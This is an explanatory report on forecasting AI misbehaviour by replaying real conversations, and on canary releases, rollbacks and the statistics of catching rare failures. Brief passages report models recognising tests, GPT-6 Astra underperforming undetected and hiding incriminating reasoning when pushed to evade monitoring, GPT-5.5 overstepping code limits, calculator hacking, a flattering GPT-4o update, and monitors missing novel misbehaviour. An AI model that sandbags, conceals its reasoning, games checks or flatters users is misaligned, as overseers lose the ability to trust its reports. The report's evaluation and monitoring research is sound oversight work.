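forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay on old prefixes ÷ replay on new prefixes) × (replay on new prefixes ÷ actual rate)

The errors can partly cancel, as when old prefixes make a rate look too high and the environment makes it look too low. For GPT-5.4, most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The prefixes can therefore explain at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least eight due to the environment.

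This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control how users' behaviour changes from month to month. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the live version, and say they have since fixed it. The prefix error was small for these models, which were successive versions of the same product a few months apart, but it may not stay small. Even under a single model, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was changing the system prompt and other settings. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

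### Checking later forecasts

OpenAI had begun using the method before it was reliable. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July the simulation had improved. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when engineers replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2.

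The researchers then replayed the same conversations with the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This time they compared two simulations, rather than a simulation with real rates, so that biases common to both simulations would cancel. They forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more sexual content (up from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies) and about 40% fewer harmful replies on mental health. The statistical threshold was loose and could flag up to about one in ten unchanged categories by chance. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the model's risk, and released the model.

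The GPT-5.6 card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future. Improving the simulation was surely right, but engineers could have kept a copy of the old version to finish the comparison. A forecast that nobody checks has no advantage over an ordinary test score, and a company that changes its method with every release may never build a record of how accurate its forecasts are.

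### When the model recognises a test

One argument for replay is that real conversations contain few signs of a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2, which had recognised nearly all traditional tests. It mistook 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones for tests, according to OpenAI. The traditional tests usually had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file named "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

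The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning to see whether it thought about tests unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, the model explicitly considered that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In the same two groups, it reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% and 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. For replayed conversations, all the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. Automated monitors judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the replays.

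A replay therefore removes much of the doubt about whether good behaviour is genuine, at least for GPT-5.2. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. In a replay before a release, the new model continues conversations in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and a more capable model might notice that those replies are not in its own style.

A model that hides its intentions would cause more trouble. For several kinds of dishonesty, the grader has to read the model's reasoning to know that a false statement was deliberate. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. A grader that misses such misbehaviour in a replay will also miss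 it after release, so the forecast will appear to have come true. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Simulating the tools

Replay is hardest when a model uses tools. Engineers can rarely reconstruct the conditions of the original session, and if they replay it on live systems, the unreleased model might do the damage they are trying to predict.

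OpenAI used another language model to simulate the tools' results. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which the company's employees had used Codex. They gave the simulating model a record of the original session so that it could repeat the earlier result when the candidate model ran the same command. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

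To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tool results, and a stronger judge might still tell the continuations apart. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones, which is better evidence of realism.

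OpenAI used this kind of replay before releasing GPT-5.5 and found slightly more misalignment than in GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor. The new model was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on what code it could change, and to make changes when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. These findings are useful to engineers because they describe specific behaviors that further training might correct.

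The same system card reports a test of how well OpenAI's monitor catches unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI removed the monitor's descriptions of known kinds and ran it again. The monitor still gave 95% of the level 3 cases a severity of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Human reviewers at the time mostly read cases rated 3 or 4, so a replay could produce a serious new failure that the monitor flagged but no person read.

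### Using public conversations

All of these results come from OpenAI's own researchers. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private, but they can replay public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The participants had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models.

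Replaying WildChat conversations worked surprisingly well given how old they are. In the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, so an outside group with access to the model and a good enough audit could have found the problem.

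Public chats are much less useful for models that carry out long tasks. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large in categories related to long tasks as in the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all misalignment categories, but the forecasts were almost certainly much worse. Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only slightly, but roughly tripled the errors for one category, concealed uncertainty.

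Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of these conversations with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Everyday chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. The researchers do not know which explanation is right, but the second should worry anyone who relies on a single alignment score.

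### What a replay leaves out

If a company adds a major tool and keeps replaying last quarter's conversations, the results apply less and less to current use, because people change how they use the model. Replaying also misses very rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Researchers can examine more of the conversations where failures are likely, then correct their estimates for the uneven sampling. OpenAI has since introduced LASER, a sampling method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick the most valuable conversations for safety tests.

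The largest omission in a replay is the user's response, because the conversation ends after the candidate model writes one message. If that message flatters someone who is becoming delusional, the grader can flag it, but the replay doesn't show whether the person would have believed it, asked for more and ended up worse off. OpenAI's preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts, possibly because the grader labelled single replies. A forecast of harmful single replies can be accurate without measuring the harm from whole conversations.

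Some developers simulate the user as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests its customer-service assistant on artificial customers, played by a language model, who react to each answer. Across four versions of the assistant already in use, failure scores in simulation correlated strongly with those in real conversations, though four is a very small sample. The researchers then tried 29 configurations of openly available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and put the best one into a live A/B test. The share of customers who completed their request without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

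Nubank's customers mostly want a card replaced or delivered, so a language model can imitate them fairly well. Imitating a lonely teenager over several weeks is much harder. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm, delusions and emotional dependence, and a grader checks every reply. Because the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, these tests can show how a model fails under pressure but not how often real people will encounter those failures.

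## Canary releases, traffic ramps and rollback

In a canary release, the new version answers ordinary users who have not volunteered to test it. Engineers can see how it behaves in the live service, which they cannot learn from replayed conversations because those stop after one reply that no user reads. But the new version can also harm the people using it, so engineers keep the group small and watch it closely.

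### Splitting the traffic

A load balancer, the software that decides which server handles each request, sends a small share of requests to servers running the new version. These servers are the canary, and the servers still running the old version are the control. Engineers compare the two on the same measures over the same period. If the canary looks no worse, they increase its share of requests. If the result is unclear, they keep the share the same, and if the canary looks worse, they send its traffic back to the old version.

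Google's engineers give an example in which a new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If everyone gets it at once, 20% of all requests fail until someone rolls it back. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%). The example assumes that engineers take equally long to notice the fault either way, which is reasonable when one request in five fails but optimistic for subtler faults. It also counts only failed requests. Google's engineers acknowledge that this doesn't measure the harm from a leak of private data, and it also leaves out the harm from dangerous advice to one person.

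If a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails on 20% of its requests, while the control has almost no errors, the error rate for the whole service is about 1%, which may look like ordinary noise on a chart. Engineers therefore record which version answered each request and chart each version's error rate separately, so that the canary's failures are easy to see.

Some teams skip the control, replace the whole service at once and compare the days after the change with the days before. This is risky because traffic changes even without a release. After a Monday release, engineers may be comparing a working day with a weekend. With language models, people's standards also change. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* reported on a study by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models.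 For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. A company that compared this month's complaints with last quarter's might conclude that an unchanged model was getting worse. Users judge a canary and a control running side by side by the same rising standards, so the effect largely cancels out.

Even then, the two groups can differ for reasons unrelated to the update. Newly started servers have empty caches (stores of recent results that speed up later requests), so a canary may look slow because it is new. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley draw on experience at Google and the navigation app Waze to recommend starting a second group of servers on the old version, with the same size and traffic as the canary, as the control. They also suggest checking the analysis by running the same version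 in both groups, since any problem it then reports is an error in the analysis.

Splitting a conversation between the new model (the canary) and the old one (the control) makes the two harder to compare. Google's engineers point out that when a client's first request goes to the canary and the second to the control, the canary's answer may change what the client sends next. In a chat this happens all the time, because the model reads the earlier messages before it replies. If the old model takes over from the new one, the new model's mistakes can affect its replies. Engineers can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one version, but then a user assigned to a faulty version gets it for every reply.

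### Size, duration and what to measure

A canary has to be large enough and run long enough to receive a representative sample of the service's requests. A little traffic is enough if the requests are much alike, but a chatbot needs more because its users ask for things as different as recipes and help with tax returns. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at night, when traffic is low, can miss them.

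For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google's engineers advise running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. The same reasoning applies to a model that works alone for six hours on a task, because a one-hour canary would end before the model finished.

How often a team releases limits how long its canaries can run. Google's engineers strongly advise running only one at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results and make the state of the service hard to follow in an emergency. A team that follows this advice and releases daily cannot run week-long canaries. It has to run shorter ones or release a week of changes together. But if a bundle goes wrong, the team has to work out which change was responsible, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one. Google's engineers prefer small, frequent releases for this reason.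 This approach works well for faults that appear within hours but helps little with those that take a week of use to emerge.

Google's engineers suggest judging a canary by perhaps a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices. Processor use is a poor one for a simple web service, because it can rise without harming users and so cause false alarms. Operators who get too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or switch it off. A measure can also mislead if it covers a longer period than the canary does. Engineers who judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour may blame it for errors that happened before it began.

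A traffic ramp lets a team look for different faults at each stage. At 1% of traffic, engineers know almost nothing about the new version, so they watch for crashes and failed requests, which take little data to detect. If those look fine, they can send the new version more traffic and examine measures that vary more and so need more data. Repeating the same crash check at 1%, 10% and 50% adds little information, although heavier traffic may reveal problems with load.

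### Automatic decisions

At Google's scale, people cannot inspect every canary. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes an automated system that was then evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release software applies a change to part of a service, the canary, and specifies which machines or programs to compare. The analysis system fetches their measurements, which must cover at least five minutes, and runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control. It returns a pass or fail, and one failed check fails the whole canary. The release software can then continue, reverse the change or alert a person.

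The designers left out a confidence score because every release tool would have needed its own rule about how much confidence was enough, and they wanted that decision in one place. They also did not want to require every product engineer to understand statistics.

The system learns what is normal from earlier releases. If a measure often fails its check when nothing is wrong, the system stops counting that failure. This reduces false alarms, but if engineers keep retrying a faulty release, the system eventually accepts the fault as normal. Engineers have also ignored correct warnings and released broken software. The system can also flag an improvement, such as a new version that takes twice as long to answer but does a much better job. Releasing an AI model that reasons for longer would cause this problem.

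Waze's automatic canary analysis needs at least 50 measurements of each metric, which can take several hours, and an operator then confirms the result before the release continues. Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this estimate in an article that recommends canary software, and they do not explain how Waze calculated it.

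Prevented incidents are difficult to count because nobody finds out how much damage a stopped release would have done. Davidovič and Beyer report that the team behind Google's canary system considered letting some releases proceed after they failed their canaries, to measure the effect, but outages vary so much that the result would have been unclear. Instead, the team studied large past outages and asked which of them the system could have prevented with an extra feature. Davidovič and Beyer conclude that the system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. Groups at Google that did not use it had noticeably more of these outages, though those groups may have been less careful in other ways.

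### Bad answers without error codes

On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the errors started at 17:23 UTC, the company announced an investigation at 17:29, and all the errors had ended by 19:20. A computer can count failed requests within seconds because each one returns an error code, but a bad answer such as the almond cake does not.

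Ordinary canaries depend on signals like those codes. In *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a talk about Microsoft's Azure Copilot assistant, Burns (2025) explained that new models and prompts rarely give a clear "working" or "broken" signal. Almost any change improves some answers and worsens others, so a team has to judge the overall effect across many different requests.

A company can have another model grade the replies, but the grader makes mistakes too. Suppose 1% of the control's replies are bad and 1.8% of the canary's are. The grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, so it will flag about 2.8% of the control's replies and 3.4% of the canary's. Bad replies are 80% more common in the canary, but flags are only about a fifth more common, and most flags in both groups are false alarms. An engineer who sees 3.4% instead of 2.8% on one afternoon could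 easily attribute the difference to chance.

Some quality faults end quickly. A notice copied by Pingoru (2026), a service that tracks outages, describes a fault in Anthropic's structured outputs, which are replies that must follow a format set by the customer. The fault lasted from 16:10 UTC on 22 April until 01:59 the next morning, a little under ten hours. Customers' software often reads such replies directly, so a bad one may cause an obvious failure, while a slightly worse answer in ordinary prose is harder to notice.

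### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Claude made some of its answers worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then released them to small canary groups, but these steps did not stop the bugs.

The routing bug began on 5 August. Anthropic was preparing servers that let Claude Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of a word). Some shorter requests went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

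These percentages understate how many people got a bad answer. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The load balancer tended to keep a user on the same server, so people who got one bad answer were likely to get more, while their colleagues noticed nothing.

The corruption bug began on 25 August with a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made Claude give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and someone who asked for code might find an obvious syntax error. The bug affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

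The compiler bug began with a fix to an earlier problem. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and then choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 engineers discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token on TPUs, and they added a workaround. By August 2025 they believed they had found the underlying cause. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so ranked different tokens as most likely. On 26 August the engineers released code to correct this and removed the workaround.

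But the workaround had also been hiding a flaw in the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip. The flaw affected a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on the model and the number of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, which was sensible, because engineers can reverse a change they have good reason to suspect before they can fully explain how it does the damage.

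Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One wrong token in the middle of a long answer annoys the reader but may not change the final result, which is what many benchmarks score. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Some users complained in early August, before tests had detected the first bug, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. By then there were two more bugs. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, which looked harmless.

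That change would have been hard to judge with a canary, because the rest of the service, which serves as the control, already had the routing bug. A canary shows whether a new version is worse than the current one, so each new version can pass while the service gets slowly worse over weeks. For this reason, Google's engineers recommend also checking the service against fixed targets. A team running a language model could keep asking it the same demanding questions and compare the scores with those from months earlier.

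Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback, so the engineers could not simply search for bad answers and look for a pattern. These limits make users' reports much more valuable. They also protect people who discuss their health or their employer's secrets with Claude, and a few weeks of slightly worse answers would not justify dropping them.

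The routing bug affected 0.8% of requests for 24 days, far longer than most canaries last, and nobody identified it. A deliberate canary of the same size might have caught it, because engineers would have known which requests to compare. Here they did not know that a separate group existed. Still, the bug is a reason not to treat a week without apparent problems at 1% of traffic as proof that a version is fine.

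Anthropic afterwards developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and added a check for unexpected characters before release. It stopped using the faulty shortcut and accepted slightly slower processing. It also promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service. Of these measures, the live tests would help most with a routing bug, because a test that engineers send straight to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty routing.

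### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had promised better detection, but in spring 2026 it again took weeks to explain complaints about quality. This time the cause was the three changes to Claude Code described earlier. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released the faulty change to resumed sessions, and on 16 April it added the word limits to the system prompt. Customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected.

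Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting deliberately. In its internal tests, the lower setting gave slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter delays, and the company thought users would prefer that. Users soon complained. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible so that people could change it themselves, but most kept the default. It restored the higher setting on 7 April. A better canary might have revealed the complaints sooner, but Anthropic knew about the loss in quality before the release and had misjudged how much users would mind.

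The session bug was a more ordinary failure of detection. Claude became forgetful and repetitive in sessions resumed after a long break, but engineers could not reproduce the problem at first because two unrelated experiments interfered. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages, and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers had. As a result, Claude Code often worked better for the staff who used it every day than it did for customers.

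The bug also made the servers reprocess material they would normally have reused. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. The assistant's forgetfulness and the quickly reached limits look like separate problems, so an engineer might reasonably assign them to different teams.

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. The prompt change came six days after the session bug ended, but users probably experienced all three as one long decline. When problems overlap, engineers who make the right repair may think they fixed the wrong thing because complaints continue. After Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting, people with long-idle sessions would have had a forgetful model for three more days.

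Neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced the complaints. During the investigation, Anthropic reran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty session code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. One bug is very little evidence, but this suggests that reviewers had been looking at too little of the surrounding code.

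Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a soak period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout, which suggests that some earlier changes had gone out without these steps. These are good measures, but a gradual rollout would have helped with the session bug only if someone had compared long-idle sessions separately, because the bug didn't affect other sessions.

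### OpenAI's search for a cause

OpenAI ran a similar investigation in autumn 2025, after more users began to complain about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own use or in its main product statistics. OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup customers used. Engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a change on or off for some users) and were removing 80 more.

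Having many feature switches can spoil a comparison between a new release and the control. If users have different combinations of switches, the control is a mixture of slightly different products, and a change may cause trouble in only a few of them. Removing switches leaves fewer combinations in which a bug could go unnoticed, though it doesn't find the bug.

The team improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the assistant became less accurate when it had to summarise a long conversation repeatedly. One bug made the model change language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A fault that rare would hardly change headline statistics, but users who encounter it will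 remember it.

OpenAI's inquiry missed a fault in the Codex command-line program that Fitch, an outside developer, describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. The fault reached users on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and Fitch reported its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. The program gave no obvious error message, and the fault appeared only in released versions on computers with certain settings. Fitch is describing his own discovery, so he may overstate its importance, but his dates match the public OpenAI code records he links to.

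### From first exposure to reversal

For seven of these failures, Anthropic and OpenAI published enough dates to measure how long the fault affected users. This period runs from the start of the release to the first fix or reversal.

| Failure | Began | When the company noticed | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Investigation opened in late August | 4 September | 30 |
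| Claude: stray characters and broken code | 25 August 2025 | By 28 August for Opus 4.1 | 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 8 |
| Claude: compiler bug | 25–26 August 2025 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5 | About 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon after release | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning in old sessions | 26 March 2026 | Not published; over a week to find the cause | 10 April | 15 |
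| Claude Code: word limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | During the wider investigation | 20 April | 4 |
| ChatGPT: flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | Rollback began 28 April | 4 |

Five of the seven faults lasted longer than the fictional company's four-day ramp, so with one-day waits the company would have released each of those five to every user before reversing it. These faults mostly ran without a deliberate small canary group, so the same fault limited to 1% of users would probably have produced fewer complaints and taken longer to recognise.

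All seven failures reached the public, so nobody can use them to calculate the share of faults that canaries catch. Companies have little reason to publish detailed accounts of bad versions they stopped at 1% of traffic. Faults that no one noticed are also missing, so the typical lag may be longer than in these figures. To estimate how well canaries work, outsiders would need to know how many candidates a company tested, how many it stopped and how many later needed reversing.

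The totals also combine delays with different causes. With the routing bug, most of the 30 days had passed before Anthropic opened an investigation, so the main problem was detection. With the session bug, diagnosis alone took over a week. With the lower reasoning setting, the company knew what it had changed and heard the complaints early, but it spent most of the 34 days deciding whether to change it back, a delay that a better canary would do little to shorten.

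The stray-character bug was fixed sooner in Opus 4.1 than the eight days suggest. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back a faulty software release for Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the stray-character bug, which remained in Sonnet 4 for another five days. A team that finds a serving fault in one model should check every other model that received the same change.

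A company can also reverse a fault before it has fully explained it. Anthropic first rolled back the compiler bug on 4 September, for Haiku 3.5. It announced only on 12 September, in its running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the root causes of all the problems. That day it also identified the bug in Opus 3 and rolled it back there.

A finished fix takes time to reach all users. Anthropic began rolling out its fix for the routing bug on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's cloud on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. Some users may therefore have waited two weeks longer than the table suggests, although very few requests on Google's and Amazon's platforms had gone to the wrong servers.

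Rollback is quickest when the old version is still running. In a blue/green deployment, engineers keep two complete copies of a service and switch traffic between them, so they can reverse a release by switching back. This takes twice the computing resources, which is expensive for a large language model. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o slowly to keep the service stable.

Its change to the system prompt the night before was much faster. But an emergency prompt edit is also a model update, written in a hurry and sent to many people. Anthropic tested its two sentences about word limits for weeks, and they still made Claude worse at programming, so engineers should watch an emergency edit at least as closely as the release it is meant to fix.

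## How much exposure a rare or slow failure needs

A canary has to run longer to catch a rarer failure. If a new version fails on one request in five, engineers notice within minutes. If it gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in ten million, a team can watch 1% of its traffic for a week, see nothing wrong and release the faulty version to everyone. A team can calculate in advance how much traffic it needs to catch a failure of a given frequency. But some harms develop in one person over weeks of use, and extra traffic doesn't make them appear sooner.

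### The rule of three

Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the chance of seeing at least one failure to reach 95%, (1 − *p*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

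If a failure occurs in a conversation with a small probability *p*, a sample of 1/*p* conversations has only about a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. The average is one per sample, but some samples contain two or three and others none. Medical researchers use the same calculation to plan trials. In *Reactogenicity of an Inactivated, Split-Virion Quadrivalent Influenza Vaccine in Infants and Children*, a sample of 300 children gives a 63.3% chance of seeing a reaction that affects 1 child in 300, and a sample of 600 gives a 95.1% chance of seeing one that affects 1 in 200.

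For a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day, the table shows how long each stage needs for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

| Prevalence | Conversations needed | At 1% of traffic | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours | 43 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |

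By the same rule, a team that sees no failures in *n* conversations can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below 3/*n*. A day at 1% of traffic covers a million conversations, so even if the team sees no failures that day, the prevalence could still be 3 in a million. That would mean 300 failures a day at full traffic.

Each period in the table is long enough for three failures on average, so a smaller stage spreads the same number of failures over more days. With a smaller stage, fewer people are harmed while the company works out what is happening. The total number of failures is the prevalence times daily conversations times the share of traffic times the number of days the fault lasts. If a fault with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000 lasts 30 days, as long as Anthropic's routing bug did, it causes 300 failures at 1% of traffic and 30,000 at full traffic.

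This assumes that someone recognises every failure. If only one in 50 people who get the almond cake recipe complains, the company needs 50 times as many conversations for a 95% chance of at least one complaint. By then, about 150 people will have received the recipe, whatever the size of the stage. At 1% of traffic and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the wait grows from 7 hours to 15 days.

### Telling two versions apart

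One failure does not show that the new version is worse, because the old version may have the same fault. It also gives little information about how common the failure is. A single failure in 300,000 conversations is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 12 million to 1 in 54,000. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a plan for a drug study, calls for more patients than are needed to find one case. About 3,800 patients would probably include at least one case of a side effect that occurs in 0.079% of people, but the researchers plan to enrol 20,000 because they want to estimate the rate and find out who is at risk.

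To compare two versions with rare failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a team needs roughly this many conversations with each:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 is based on the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the old version fails in 1 conversation per 100,000 and the new one in 2, the formula gives about 2.35 million conversations per version. At 1% of traffic, the example service would need more than two days to collect that many, compared with 7 hours to see a single failure.

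A canary needs roughly half that number if the team compares it with all the remaining traffic, because such a large control group measures the old rate precisely. Even then, small changes take too long to detect. A 1% canary would need more than 80 days to detect a rise from 1 to 1.1 per 100,000. An even split would need just over three days, which is why Xu and colleagues recommended moving quickly to 50%.

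Drug researchers also need more patients when they have to compare groups. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, 1,250 patients without a single liver problem would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems in any group of emergency patients, so they added a control group of similar size and planned for another 10,000 patients from a different period.

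### Graders that make mistakes

False alarms are already common when 1% of replies are bad, and they far outnumber the real cases when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches every real failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of good conversations. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a failure, the grader raises about 100 false alarms for each real case.

At 1% of traffic, the example service would have about 1,010 flagged conversations a day, ten of them real failures. A small team of reviewers could read them all. At full traffic there would be 101,000 a day, and the team would have to read a sample or find a better grader. A second, independent check that let through only 1% of the false alarms would leave one false alarm for each real failure. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, so the second check could remove far fewer false alarms.

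If the real failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000 from one version to the next, the flagged rate rises only from 101 to 102. Without human review, the team would need about 159 million conversations per version to detect the change, 68 times as many as with a perfect grader.

Errors that are more common with one version than the other can create a false difference or hide a real one, as Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain for drug studies in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For example, if a new model writes longer replies, the grader might wrongly flag 0.11% of them instead of 0.10%. That would add ten false alarms per 100,000 conversations, ten times the real increase in this example. Reviewers can correct for this by reading flagged replies from both versions without knowing which model wrote them.

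### Many conversations from one person

The calculations so far treat conversations as independent, but people often return to the same subject, and a faulty server may keep serving the same user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By the rule of three, 10,000 messages should be enough to find one such message. But if those messages came from 100 heavy users, the chance that any of them was affected would be only 14%. To find one affected user, the company would need messages from about 2,000 different people.

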